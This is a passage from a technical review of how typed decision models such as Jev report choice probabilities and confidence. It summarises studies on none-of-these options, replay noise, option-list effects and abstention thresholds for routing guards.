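Lee separated the effects of the two parts of the restriction by adding a condition in which the model could write anything but had to stop after one line. For the smallest model in Korean, the one-line limit lowered correct abstention by 20.0 points and the list of names then raised it by 19.5, so two large effects nearly cancelled out. The list helped mainly by making the output readable. Across the experiment, it turned 698 wrong results on abstention items into right ones, and in 545 of them the model's earlier reply had contained no readable answer. The large gains in tool choice for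 the 4B model came mostly from the one-line limit, perhaps because Lee's scoring counts a reply that names several tools as wrong.

The experiment also gives a reason to check the answer mass, the total probability on allowed answers before rescaling. Lee measured the share of first-token probability that fell outside the allowed names. In an exploratory analysis, this share strongly predicted how much the restriction worsened the result for an item, but only when it was above about 0.48. The models were small, and the threshold may differ for other models. If about half of the probability falls outside the list, the rescaled share of "None" is weak evidence of what the model would have done without the restriction.

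### Designing and testing a none option

A team can test a router's none option by running the same labelled tickets in four ways.

| | Without "none of these" | With "none of these" |
|---|---|---|
| Right department listed | Accuracy when the router must choose | Right answers lost to the option |
| Right department removed | Probabilities of forced wrong picks | Wrong picks that the option fails to prevent |

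The top row repeats the comparison by Ling and colleagues, and the bottom right cell is the test by Kim and Jung. A prompt change that improves one result can worsen the other, so the team needs both tests. Somebody also has to check the bottom-row tickets by hand, because another department may be able to handle a ticket after its first choice is removed. Real messages that fit no department, such as job applications, belong in the test too, since they may look very different from ordinary tickets with an option removed.

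Running the router again without the none option, on the tickets it abandoned, shows how many correct answers were lost by offering the option. With four departments, random guessing is right 25% of the time. Again assuming that the router either can identify the right department or guesses at random, the share of tickets it can identify is (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75. If it gets 70% of the abandoned tickets right on the second run, it can identify the department for about 60% of them, so it abstains too often when it has the option.

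The prompt should say that the list may contain no suitable department, since that instruction worked better than a general request for caution. Several labels are worth trying, including a meaningless one such as "Cerulean". If the model assigns as many tickets to "Cerulean" as to "none of these", it is probably using the option as a catch-all. Separate options for "no department fits" and "not enough information" might distinguish the two reasons for abstaining, but the models gave poor explanations in the logic test, so the labels should be checked against known cases.

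The effect of the none option's position needs to be tested on individual tickets as well as on average. In tests by Ling and colleagues, moving "Unknown" changed the abstention rates by at most 4.1 points. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) also found a small average effect, yet 7.8% of items switched between an answer and an abstention when only the option's position changed. Averaging the probabilities over several option orders reduces the effect of position but requires extra passes. All these checks apply equally to a typed decision model such as Jev, because its caller also writes and places the none option.

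A guard can then use the probability of "none" as one signal, with a threshold set on labelled tickets. But a "none" pick doesn't prove that no department fits. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages fit no department, and a router picks "none" at the rates from the logic test, 85.1% when "none" is the right answer and 34.5% when it isn't. The router would pick "none" for about 43 of the 50 and for 328 of the other 950, so only about 12% of its "none" picks would be right. Messages marked "none" should therefore go to a person or a second model instead of a rejection folder. A low probability on "none" doesn't prove that a department fits either, because models often pick a wrong option when the right one is removed, even on problems they can solve.

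## Audits of a commercial decision model: what its confidence number measures

A typed decision model returns its choice distribution with every answer, so a guard doesn't need the workarounds that ordinary language models require. The caller still has to find out how stable those probabilities are and what changes them. Most published checks concern Jev, TypeSafe's commercial model, and several concern open models that copied its interface.

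### Jev and its copies

TypeSafe released Jev in early access in mid-September 2026 for quick decisions inside software, such as routing, content moderation and triage. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), claims that Jev is more accurate when its confidence is higher, and that it returns similar answers for similar inputs. Almeida also writes that Jev can't hallucinate. It can only return options the caller listed, but it can still pick the wrong one.

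A request contains a text, called the state, and one or more questions about it. A Choice question asks for one of several named options, a Score question asks for a level on an ordered scale, and a Noul question asks for the probability that a statement is true. As a Choice question, the support ticket would look roughly like this:

```
{
  "state": "You charged me for a parcel that never came.",
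  "questions": {
    "department": {
      "type": "choice",
      "instructions": "Which department should handle this?",
      "criteria": {
        "billing": "charges, invoices and refunds",
        "shipping": "deliveries and lost parcels",
        "technical support": "faults and error messages",
        "sales": "prices and new orders",
        "none of these": "no department above fits"
      }
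    }
  }
}
```

With the ticket's probabilities, the main part of the reply would be:

```
{
  "department": {
    "choice": "billing",
    "probabilities": {
      "billing": 0.34, "shipping": 0.26,
      "technical support": 0.18, "sales": 0.10,
      "none of these": 0.12
    },
    "confidence": 0.18
  }
}
```

Within days, developers released open models with the same interface, including Kev, Laya and VON. Their quality varies a lot. On 10,938 questions in *General Decision Models*, Jev was right 78.4% of the time, the largest version of Kev 77.2% and Laya 26.3%. A finding about one model may not hold for another.

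Models can also compute the confidence field differently. In Thoughtworks' *Evaluating decision models for document categorization*, Laya sorted a legal document into one of four categories and gave "legal" a probability of 0.826. Its confidence field was also 0.826, the top probability. Jev's formula would give the same distribution a confidence of 0.77. A caller who switched from Laya to Jev and kept a threshold of 0.80 would start withholding such answers, even if the probabilities stayed the same.

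### What the returned confidence leaves out

For a Choice question, Jev's returned confidence depends only on the top probability and the number of options. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) points out that (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) therefore both get 0.40. With five options, distributions that get the same confidence can differ more. The first row below is the near tie from the theory section, and the second has the same top probability with the rest spread evenly.

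| Choice distribution | Returned confidence | Top-two margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.48, 0.47, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| (0.48, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.41 |

If the probabilities are right, each pick is wrong 52% of the time, so a guard that only counts errors should treat them alike. But the first pick could easily change if Jev received the same request again, while the second almost certainly wouldn't. The first also narrows the choice to two departments, which would help the person who reads the ticket. A guard that reads only the confidence field can't use either fact, so it makes sense to save the full distribution.

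The guard also has to read the `choice` field, because the returned confidence is just as high when "none of these" wins.

AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes the confidence value as a summary of how concentrated the probabilities are. That description fits Score questions better than Choice questions. For a Score question, Imperatrice and colleagues give the documented formula as

c = max(0, 1 − D/D₀)

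where D is the average distance from the most probable level, weighted by probability, and D₀ is the average distance from the middle of the scale under an even split. Suppose the middle of five levels has a probability of 0.60. If the other 0.40 is on the next level, D is 0.4, D₀ is 1.2 and the confidence is 0.67. If the 0.40 is at one end of the scale, D doubles and the confidence falls to 0.33. A Choice question would return 0.50 in both cases. Noul questions return a probability and no separate confidence.

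So a threshold chosen for one type of question doesn't carry over to another, and neither do the probabilities. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) asked Jev to compare pairs of answers using all three question types. The Choice and Noul probabilities for the same answer differed by 0.055 on average, and one close decision came out differently.

### How much identical requests differ

Identical requests to Jev usually return the same choice, but often with slightly different probabilities. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) ran 1,273 questions three times. Jev picked the same option in all three runs for 98.1% of the questions, but returned the same four probabilities for only 44.6%. Four other decision models in that study returned identical probabilities every time, so a hosted service doesn't have to vary like this.

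Sending Jev 1.14 the same request twice usually changes its probabilities only slightly. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent it the same 50 comparisons of two answers twice. No decision changed, and the probability of the first answer changed by 0.014 on average and 0.070 at most. With two options, the returned confidence is twice the top probability, minus one, so it changes twice as much, by 0.028 on average and 0.14 at most. With five options, it changes 1.25 times as much as the top probability.

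Choices are less stable on harder questions. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) sent each question eight times with the options in the same order. Jev 1.13 picked the same option all eight times on 84.9% of questions and Jev 1.14 on 83.6%, still higher than all six language models compared. That supports Almeida's claim about consistency, at least relative to those models.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. In the same test, only 54% to 55% of the answers that Jev gave all eight times were right. A guard that repeated each request and released unanimous answers would have let the wrong ones through too.

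Imperatrice and colleagues found a case where neither repetition nor a high threshold would help. They asked Jev 1.13 whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. The second can't be more probable than the first. Jev got the well-known version of this problem right in all 500 responses and their edited version wrong in all 500, with an average confidence of 94% to 95%. Across 30 more scenarios, it was wrong in 54% of 15,000 responses. They chose these problems because people tend to get them wrong, so the error rate is of little use for estimating how often Jev gets tickets wrong. But the example shows that a stable, concentrated distribution can be badly wrong.

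#### Leaving room around the threshold

Replay noise matters most for cases near the threshold. If a guard requires a top probability of 0.50, the ticket at 0.34 will be withheld however often the caller resends it. A case at 0.51 might pass on one call and fail on the next, so choosing between thresholds of 0.50 and 0.51 is pointless for a single call.

The caller can raise the threshold by the size of the noise. If 0.50 is the lowest acceptable value, a threshold of 0.57 allows for the largest change among the 50 comparisons, although a larger sample would probably contain a larger change. Raising the threshold reduces coverage. The caller could instead resend only the cases between 0.43 and 0.57 and average the probabilities. If the noise is independent from call to call, averaging four calls halves it.

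The same caution applies to the margin between the top two options. In the near tie, billing leads shipping by 0.01, which is less than the average change between two calls. A guard that requires a minimum margin should set it well above that average change. It should also log the probabilities behind each decision, because a later replay may not reproduce them.

### How the option list changes the odds

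Adding an option to a list has to lower some of the other probabilities, but it shouldn't necessarily change the odds between two existing options. If billing is twice as likely as shipping, adding "press office" should leave it twice as likely. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, and softmax preserves it as long as the new option leaves the other logits unchanged.

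In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) used 299,463 calls to Jev 1.13 to test whether adding an option changes the odds between the existing ones. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the main data. The texts were 1,000 banking queries from BANKING77, 1,000 queries from CLINC150, which covers a wider range of requests, and 500 news items from AG News. For each text, they first offered Jev two options, the right label and the wrong label that Jev had ranked highest in an earlier run. They then added a third option and measured how far the odds between the first two moved.

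They measured the natural log of the odds, after adding 0.005 to each probability because Jev rounds to two decimals and often returns exact zeros. A guard that uses the log ratio of the top two probabilities needs a similar adjustment. To separate real shifts from replay noise, they ran every list twice, squared the shift between lists, and subtracted half the sum of the squared differences between repeats. If the noise is independent, the remainder equals the squared systematic shift on average.

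They measured the shifts on 647 "contested" texts, about a quarter of the total, where the right label and its rival each had a probability of at least 0.05. The table gives the results for banking queries. Its last column covers all 1,000 banking queries and counts a change of top choice under either of two orderings.

| Added option | Typical shift in log odds | Equivalent change in odds | Probability the new option took | Top choice changed |
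|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news topic | 0.20 | 1.22 times | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Random banking label | 0.20 | 1.22 times | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| Label similar to the right answer | 0.31 | 1.36 times | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| Label similar to the wrong answer | 0.32 | 1.38 times | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong answer | 0.52 | 1.68 times | 10.4% | 14.7% |

Repeating the same request changed the top choice in 1.0% of cases. Adding an unrelated news topic as a third option shifted the odds between the original two, even though the topic itself received almost no probability, so Jev's score for each option seems to depend on the rest of the list. Accuracy was 85.5% with two options and between 85.3% and 86.1% with three, so a team that checked only accuracy after editing the list would miss the shift.

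A guard with a fixed threshold could still behave differently. Rajput and colleagues calculate that a shift of 0.3 in the log odds would move a probability of 0.70 to about 0.63 or 0.76, depending on its direction. Either change is much larger than the average difference of 0.014 between two identical requests.

In an independent check, *Prism-1* (2026) also tested Jev 1.13 with added options and compared the results with 31 identical copies of each question. The switch rate was 3.4% with added options and 1.3% with identical copies, so replay noise is unlikely to explain the effect.

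#### Long lists and near-duplicates

The shifts grew as the list got longer. With unrelated options as padding, the typical shift in log odds was 0.26 for a list of four, 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. At 255, a probability of 0.70 could become anything from about 0.46 to 0.86. The padding also favoured the wrong answer and lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 81.4%. Padding with labels from the same subject lowered accuracy less, from 85.4% to 83.9%.

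Near-duplicate options cause a different problem because they can split probability between them. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the right answer kept nearly all its probability, going from 0.656 to 0.640. The paraphrase took about a third of the two wrong answers' combined probability. If Jev divides the leading option's probability in the same way, a list with both "billing" and "payments" could split a probability of 0.60 into about 0.40 and 0.20. A guard with a threshold of 0.50 would then withhold a ticket that Jev had assigned fairly clearly. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment paraphrased only wrong answers, but removing duplicates is easy and has little downside.

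Each threshold should be used with only one list of options. If a company adds a department, it should score its labelled tickets again with the new list before relying on the old threshold. The order of the options should also stay fixed, because individual questions can be very sensitive to order, even though Rajput and colleagues found almost no average preference for the first of two options. When Imperatrice and colleagues reversed the two options in a problem about reducing risks, the share of responses choosing the better one fell from 99.6% to 65.6%. The average confidence was 34% in the first order and 11% in the second, so most guards would have withheld the answer either way.

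#### Asking about each option separately

Rajput and colleagues also replaced the Choice question with one yes/no question per option, all in the same request. Adding other options then hardly changed the ratio between two options' "yes" probabilities, with a typical shift of at most 0.02 on lists of up to 128 options. However, picking the option with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than using the Choice question. With 128 options, its accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 84.9% for Choice.

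They suggest using Choice to select an answer and yes/no questions to get scores comparable across lists. For the ticket, Jev would pick billing from the full list, and the guard would check the probability of "yes" to "Should billing handle this message?" Both questions can go in one request, because adding as many as 128 unrelated questions changed the average Choice probability by less than 0.001. The study didn't test whether the yes/no probability separates right picks from wrong ones, so a team would have to compare that probability with the top Choice probability on its own labelled tickets.

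The alternatives to Jev also had drawbacks. Adding an option shifted the log odds by only 0.01 to 0.03 in Kev-4B, an open copy that scores each option independently. But Kev-4B's accuracy on a contested subset fell from 74.7% with two options to 57.8% with 255 unrelated ones, a larger drop than Jev's, which was from 72.9% to 62.7%. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an ordinary language model, was the least stable of the three, as adding one option shifted its log odds by 0.70 to 1.10.

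### Option names that override their definitions

A caller states a routing rule in an option's written definition, and the option's name is supposed to be only a label for the answer. Azizi and colleagues tested whether this holds in the open copies, three versions of Laya and one of VON. They did not test Jev. On 833 questions about sentiment and about whether one text follows from another, they swapped the option names but left each definition attached to its original meaning. A model that followed the definitions would give the same answers under the new names.

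| Model | Accuracy, matching names | Accuracy, swapped names | AUROC of confidence, matching | AUROC of confidence, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, typed-decision version | 84.9% | 13.6% | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Laya, English version | 86.7% | 12.4% | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Laya, multilingual version | 79.2% | 21.8% | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| VON | 85.1% | 85.1% | 0.81 | 0.81 |

All three versions of Laya followed the options' names rather than their definitions. After the names were swapped, the models' confidence tended to be higher on wrong answers than on right ones. A model that ignored the definitions would give much the same result. Nearly all the questions had two options, so swapping the names would turn its right answers into wrong ones and the reverse, while its confidence stayed about the same. An AUROC of 0.81 should then become 1 − 0.81, or 0.19, and the observed value was 0.24. For the other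 two versions, the same calculation gives 0.18 and 0.27, which almost match the table.

The average confidence gave little warning. For the typed-decision version of Laya, it fell from 0.40 to 0.34 while accuracy fell by 71 points.

Few callers would swap their option names by mistake, but Azizi and colleagues also found that ordinary names can lower accuracy. They generated 3,500 support tickets for which the right answer depended on a rule stated only in the definitions, such as escalating a ticket if an Enterprise customer asks for a refund. The typed-decision version of Laya was right on 74.2% of the tickets when the options were named "escalate" and "hold", and on 89.3% when they were named "A" and "B".

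The cause was how the software writes options into the model's input. Laya includes each option's name and definition, while VON includes only the definition. When Azizi and colleagues removed the names from Laya's input, its answers no longer depended on them. When they added the names to VON's input, its accuracy with swapped names fell from 85.1% to 22.8%. They changed nothing else in either model. But names can also be useful, since removing them lowered the accuracy of Laya's typed-decision version on the sentiment and inference questions from 84.9% to 80.7%.

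Jev may have a similar weakness. Azizi and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues in which renaming the options caused large changes in Jev's answers. But the reversed confidence ranking comes only from Laya, and TypeSafe hasn't published how Jev processes names and definitions, so we can't assume that Jev's confidence reverses in the same way.

Another fault affected all four open models, including VON. Adding "Is it false that" to a yes/no question barely changed the probability of "yes", so most right answers became wrong. Anyone who uses yes/no questions as a second score should phrase them positively and test any negative wording first.

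#### Testing renamed options

Azizi and colleagues propose a check that needs only two calls and no labelled data. The caller asks the same question twice, changing the option names but not the definitions, and compares the distributions. If they differ, the names are influencing the decision.

Jev often returns different probabilities for identical requests, so the comparison needs a baseline. A team could send a few hundred tickets twice with the original option names and once with the options renamed "A" to "E". If the two original runs disagree on 2% of picks and the renamed run disagrees with them on 12%, the names affect Jev's picks. The team can then use the labelled tickets to check which version is more accurate.

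If the names have to stay, the guard can withhold cases where the two versions disagree. In the test with the escalation rules, this raised the accuracy of Laya's typed-decision version from 74.2% to 89.2% at 81% coverage. Using "A" and "B" instead of the names gave 89.3% accuracy on all the tickets, so the second call is worthwhile mainly when the names carry information that the definitions lack.

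## Audits of a commercial decision model: lists with no right answer or several

Most of the lists in these audits had one right answer. Callers also supply lists with several right answers, where a flat distribution may be harmless, and lists with none, where giving any answer is an error. Munot tested both kinds on Jev 1.13 and two competitors, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. The lists came from MetaTool, where the model picks tools for a request; HotpotQA, where it picks the passages that answer a question; and ECtHR, where it reads the facts of a human rights case and picks the articles that the state violated.

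### Several right answers

The models seldom split probability evenly between two equally good options. An even split would give each about 0.50, which a guard would treat as a weak selection. Across models and datasets, the highest-ranked right option led the lowest-ranked right one by 55 to 74 percentage points on average. For example, one HotpotQA question is whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older. Answering it requires two passages, one with each woman's date of birth, but Jev gave Rubin's passage 0.93 and Sharapova's 0.07.

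This is convenient for a router when either of two departments could handle a ticket, because the guard releases one of them, but it is a problem when the task needs every right option. For the tennis question, Jev would return a confidence of about 0.92, although its pick contains only half of the evidence.

A low probability doesn't show that an option is wrong. On MetaTool lists with two right tools, Jev gave the lower-ranked right tool a probability of 0.11 on average. After Munot removed the other right tool, Jev gave the remaining one 0.71.

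TypeSafe's documentation gives an example in which the caller selects every option with a probability of at least 0.25. In Munot's tests, the best thresholds for Jev were between 0.02 and 0.04, and they recovered the exact set of right options in only 52% to 62% of lists. Munot chose these thresholds on the same lists used to score them, so they would probably do worse on new lists. Asking a yes/no question about each option recovered the exact set in only 29% to 44% of lists. The wording of the question changed the probabilities a lot. When Munot asked whether each tennis passage supported the answer, Jev gave "yes" a probability of 0.31 for Rubin's and 0.14 for Sharapova's. When Munot asked whether the passage answered part of the question, the probabilities rose to 0.63 and 0.52.

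Munot also sent the models lists of five copies of a right option, which differed only in position and a random name. The gap between the highest and lowest probabilities averaged 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev and 37 to 79 for the other two models. In one list, Jev gave the copies 0.43, 0.11, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.22. A guard with a threshold of 0.50 would withhold that answer, although every option was right. On the same list, d1 gave the first copy 0.66, so the guard would release its answer. Whether a guard wrongly withholds an answer to a list of duplicates therefore depends partly on how strongly the model favours a position.

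### No right answer

Munot tested lists with no right answer by removing every right option. Each list then contained either its original wrong options or random ones from elsewhere in the dataset. Each table cell gives the figures for Jev, d1 and Luna, in that order.

| Dataset and wrong options | Mean top probability without a none option | Picked "none of the above" when offered |
|---|---|---|
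| MetaTool, random | 0.78, 0.74, 0.79 | 95%, 98%, 93% |
| HotpotQA, random | 0.58, 0.49, 0.71 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| MetaTool, original | 0.80, 0.77, 0.78 | not tested |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.61, 0.67, 0.65 | 84%, 88%, 79% |
| ECtHR, original | 0.83, 0.87, 0.87 | 37%, 7%, 17% |

Without a none option, a guard based on dispersion would miss many of these lists. Jev's top probability averaged 0.83 on the ECtHR lists. Since no top probability can exceed 1, at least 66% of the answers must have had one above 0.50 to reach that average. For HotpotQA with random options, where the average was 0.58, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 16%, so a guard might catch most of those lists.

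Luna sometimes refused to answer, which works like a built-in guard. It refused 46% of the lists of random options but only about 4% of most other lists. A refusal comes with no probabilities or reason, so the caller can't adjust how readily Luna refuses.

The "none" option worked very well when the wrong options were unrelated to the question. It worked much less well on the ECtHR cases, probably because an article that the court considered and found not violated still fits the facts in many ways. Similarly, a router that sorts complaints by department would probably choose "none" more reliably for a job application than for a complaint whose department is missing from the list.

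#### A legal test that measures both errors

A model can score well on such lists by picking "none" often. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) also measured this drawback. Each question gives a passage from a court opinion and asks which of five holdings (rulings on a point of law) the court took from a case it cites. Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of 5,314 questions, and added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings applied.

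When none of the listed holdings was right, Jev 1.14 still picked one on 30.1% of the questions, compared with 38% to 86% for six ordinary language models. But Jev also picked the "none" option on 26.2% of the questions that had a right holding, compared with under 8% for each language model. About 55% of Jev's "none" picks were right, and that share would be lower if fewer lists lacked a right holding.

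The probability a model gives the none option is more informative than the option it picks. Across four decision models, this probability separated questions with a right holding from those without one with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.89. A caller can therefore set a threshold on it and choose whether to accept more answers when no holding is right or more abstentions when one is.

#### When checking an option requires a calculation

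Jev can reject every option when judging each one separately and still pick one when they are presented as a list. In *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, Zhong, Li and Lai (2026) gave Jev 100 sums such as 674 + 27 − 60, each with three possible results and "None" as options. When the right result was on the list, Jev picked it 99% of the time. When a wrong number close to the right result replaced it, Jev picked "None" only 7% of the time. For the sum above, which equals 641, the numbers offered were 642, 639 and 644, and Jev picked 639.

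When the researchers instead asked a yes/no question about each result, Jev rejected all three on 99% of the sums where none was right. This depended on the question type. When they sent the same questions as a choice between "true" and "false", the rate fell to 27%. Changing the label from "None" to "Other" or "None of the above" made almost no difference.

How often Jev fails to reject a list with no right answer depends on the task. It always rejected a list of wrong results when the request stated the right result, and it made no errors on 64 refund-policy problems with no valid option. In stock-keeping problems, it picked "None" 20% of the time when the wrong results were off by at most 5, and 88% of the time when they were off by nearly 200.

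Zhong and colleagues found that "None" tended to get more probability when no result was right, even if another option still won. Their repair is to withhold the answer whenever

p_none ≥ τ

and otherwise to release the most probable result. Suppose the results get 0.55, 0.10 and 0.05, and "None" gets 0.30. The guard from the theory section would release the answer, because 0.55 passes a threshold of 0.40 and leads "None" by more than 0.10. A τ of 0.25 would withhold it. With τ chosen on separate sums, correct rejections rose from 7% to 79%, and accuracy on sums with a right result fell only from 99% to 97%.

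*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports similar evidence from 25 dialogues, in each of which five crowd workers had judged how well a chatbot recovered from its errors. Jev put more probability on its "N/A" option when more of the workers had answered "N/A". It picked that option for all seven dialogues where at least two workers had done so. It gave a rating on eight dialogues, choosing "No" each time, and was wrong on all eight.

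### A medical comparison of 23 models

The largest test of abstention in decision models comes from medicine. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Jev, ten configurations of similar models and eleven language models on 8,742 entries from 15 datasets. The tasks included triage, diagnosis, checking notes for errors and reading physiological measurements. None of the models wrote out reasoning before answering.

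In the test of missing answers, the researchers replaced the right answer with "none of the above" (NONE) in 2,382 entries from four datasets. In a separate test on 2,501 entries from six datasets, they kept the right answer and added an "ABSTAIN" option.

| Model | Right, original list | Picked NONE after replacement | Picked NONE where originally right | Picked ABSTAIN beside a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
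| Jev 1.13 | 77.6% | 65.6% | 70.1% | 4.5% |
| Jev 1.14 | 77.7% | 66.3% | 71.0% | 4.4% |
| D3-27B | 82.5% | 67.0% | 70.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma4-31B | 82.3% | 65.9% | 70.5% | 4.2% |
| Kev-4B | 67.0% | 77.4% | 86.7% | 23.9% |
| MedGemma-4B | 59.3% | 4.7% | 5.9% | 0.8% |

Replacing the right answer lowered accuracy in 21 of the 23 models. Jev then picked a wrong option on about 30% of the entries it had previously got right. Kev-4B appeared to do better, but NONE was the right answer to every altered entry, so a model that always picked it would have scored 100%. Kev-4B also picked ABSTAIN on nearly a quarter of the entries that had a right answer, which suggests that it is just more inclined to choose NONE or ABSTAIN.

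Offering the ABSTAIN option barely improved Jev 1.13's accuracy. The model was right on 75.2% of the entries it still answered, compared with 74.9% of all entries without the option. Without the option, it had been right on 75.5% of those same answered entries, so offering ABSTAIN removed some errors but also changed a few right answers into wrong ones.

The published counts imply that most of Jev's abstentions were unnecessary. Jev 1.13 picked ABSTAIN on 260 of the 2,501 entries, or 10.4%, but the average of its rates on the six datasets was 4.5%. Both figures can be true only if nearly all 260 abstentions came from the two largest datasets, which have 1,000 entries each. When Jev could not abstain, it made 99 errors on those 2,000 entries. At least 60% of the answers it replaced with ABSTAIN must therefore have been right.

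#### Scoring each option separately

Du and colleagues also compared two ways of getting the distribution. The usual way is to send the whole list as one Choice question. In option-wise binary scoring, the caller asks a yes/no question about each option, such as "Is appendicitis the correct diagnosis?", and divides each probability of "yes" by their total:

p̃ᵢ = qᵢ / Σⱼ qⱼ

If the four diagnoses get 0.84, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, the total is 0.90 and appendicitis ends up with 0.93.

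For Jev, this barely changed overall accuracy, although it had lowered accuracy in the tests by Rajput and colleagues. It did change which answers a guard would release. The next table compares the two methods when the guard releases the same number of answers, starting with those with the highest top probability. Each cell gives the Choice figure, then the option-wise figure. Higher entropy means a flatter distribution.

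| Model | Mean normalised entropy | Accuracy at 5% coverage | At 15% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.378 → 0.621 | 94.1% → 99.3% | 93.9% → 97.7% | 90.1% → 92.4% |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.395 → 0.576 | 95.4% → 99.5% | 96.3% → 97.6% | 90.0% → 90.3% |
| D3-27B | 0.430 → 0.572 | 100.0% → 99.1% | 99.4% → 95.3% | 94.9% → 90.1% |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.021 → 0.092 | 86.5% → 99.1% | 72.8% → 97.7% | 74.7% → 91.9% |
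| AnyJev | 0.080 → 0.794 | 94.5% → 67.3% | 80.2% → 60.6% | 71.2% → 60.1% |

Option-wise scoring flattened the distributions of all five models but improved answer selection in only three. Du and colleagues therefore warn against treating a flatter distribution as more reliable. D3-27B's entropy rose about as much as Jev's, but its released answers got worse. AnyJev's distribution became far flatter, and its ranking of answers collapsed. Gemma's entropy barely changed, yet its answer selection improved the most. A guard depends on the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers, and lowering all the scores doesn't widen it.

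Part of Jev's gain from option-wise scoring seems to come from breaking ties. Under Choice scoring, Jev 1.13 gave a probability of exactly 1 to 1,819 answers, 102 of which were wrong. Any selection of up to 20% of the entries contains only these tied answers, and the score can't rank them, so accuracy stayed near 94% from 5% to 20% coverage. Option-wise scoring produced no such ties. By 25% coverage, its advantage over Choice scoring had shrunk to 2.4 points for Jev 1.13 and 0.3 for Jev 1.14.

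The gain may also be smaller on a single task, because some of it comes from selecting easier tasks. With a threshold of 0.90 on the option-wise scores, 70% to 78% of the answers Jev released came from the two large datasets on which it was already about 95% accurate.

Dividing the "yes" probabilities by their total, like applying softmax, discards the evidence that every option is wrong. For example, "yes" probabilities of 0.042, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001 would give appendicitis the same 0.93 as before. A guard that uses this method should therefore also check the winning option's original "yes" probability. Du and colleagues didn't try this check on entries with the right answer removed, but the arithmetic test shows that the original "yes" probabilities can identify a missing answer when the Choice distribution doesn't.

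### Asking about abstention in two ways

A caller can offer abstention as an option on the list or ask separately whether the question has an answer. The two methods can often disagree. In *Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 6,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, on three sizes of JevK5, an open copy of Jev, but not on Jev itself. The Choice list had two possible answers and an "unable to answer" option, and the yes/no question asked whether the question could be answered.

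| Model | Average gap between the two abstention probabilities | Conflicting decisions |
|---|---|---|
| JevK5-2B | 0.19 | 36.5% |
| JevK5-4B | 0.26 | 26.7% |
| JevK5-9B | 0.21 | 17.2% |

Most of the 4B model's conflicts were in one direction. On 24.7% of questions, it leaned towards abstaining in the yes/no version and towards answering in the list version, while the reverse happened on 4.5%. A list may encourage answering because it shows the model a plausible answer. That would help if the answer is right and do harm if both possible answers are wrong, but Liu and colleagues don't report conflicts separately for answerable and unanswerable questions.

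Disagreement between a model's answers to two versions of a question may still be a useful warning. In another test, the models judged whether a response contained invented content and, separately, whether it was factually correct. The size of the contradiction predicted wrong decisions with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of this predictive power is automatic, since two contradictory answers can't both be right, but a guard could still withhold such cases if it asked a second question.

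Liu and colleagues also trained a small network to correct the probabilities. It cut the conflicts over abstention to between 13% and 18% and raised the 4B model's accuracy from 85.6% to 93.6%. The network uses the model's internal activations, so it can't be added to a hosted service such as Jev.

### Errors with a concentrated distribution and no abstention

Some errors are hard for either part of the guard to detect. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors by testing Jev 1.13 on logs in which people join and leave projects. Jev always found what had happened on a given day. But after 16 changes, it correctly identified the projects a person belonged to at the end only 53% to 80% of the time, depending on the length of the log. When it was wrong, it usually gave the projects the person had belonged to at an earlier point. Other people's entries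 caused these errors, since Jev made none when the log contained only the relevant person's changes.

Abstaining when the top probability is low can catch many of these errors. The right option's probability averaged about 0.5 after 16 changes, and the top probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83.

The researchers then added to the log a one-line summary that left out the person's last change. When the outdated state was on the list, Jev picked it in 61% to 100% of cases, even though the log contradicted it. The AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. With only two changes it was 0.26, so Jev was usually more confident when it followed the bad summary than when it didn't. This could happen in a support system if another program wrote "refund already paid" at the top of a ticket whose last message shows that the payment failed.

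Yang and colleagues added an explicit option to hand a question to a stronger model if the text didn't settle it reliably, but this didn't help. On 738 real decision tasks, Jev chose the option 1.6% of the time and caught 3 of its 40 errors. Withholding the same share of answers, starting with those whose top probability was lowest, left 95.5% of the remaining answers correct, compared with 94.5% for the option. They also trained three open models to use the option. These models then handed over 30% to 40% of their errors on the final state of the log, but only 3% to 9% of errors caused by a bad summary.

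Confident errors can also cluster in one type of question. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on 11,117 questions about what people know, believe or intend, taken from nine benchmarks. A threshold of 0.90 on the top probability kept about 47% of the answers on both ToMATO and SimpleToM. It cut the error rate from 16.4% to 1.8% on ToMATO, but only from 40.9% to 34.9% on SimpleToM, which includes questions about how people will behave given what they know. A team that set its threshold using only questions like ToMATO's would have no warning of the high error rate on questions like SimpleToM's.

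### Which failures each part of the guard catches

The table sets out how the two parts of the guard did on each kind of failure.

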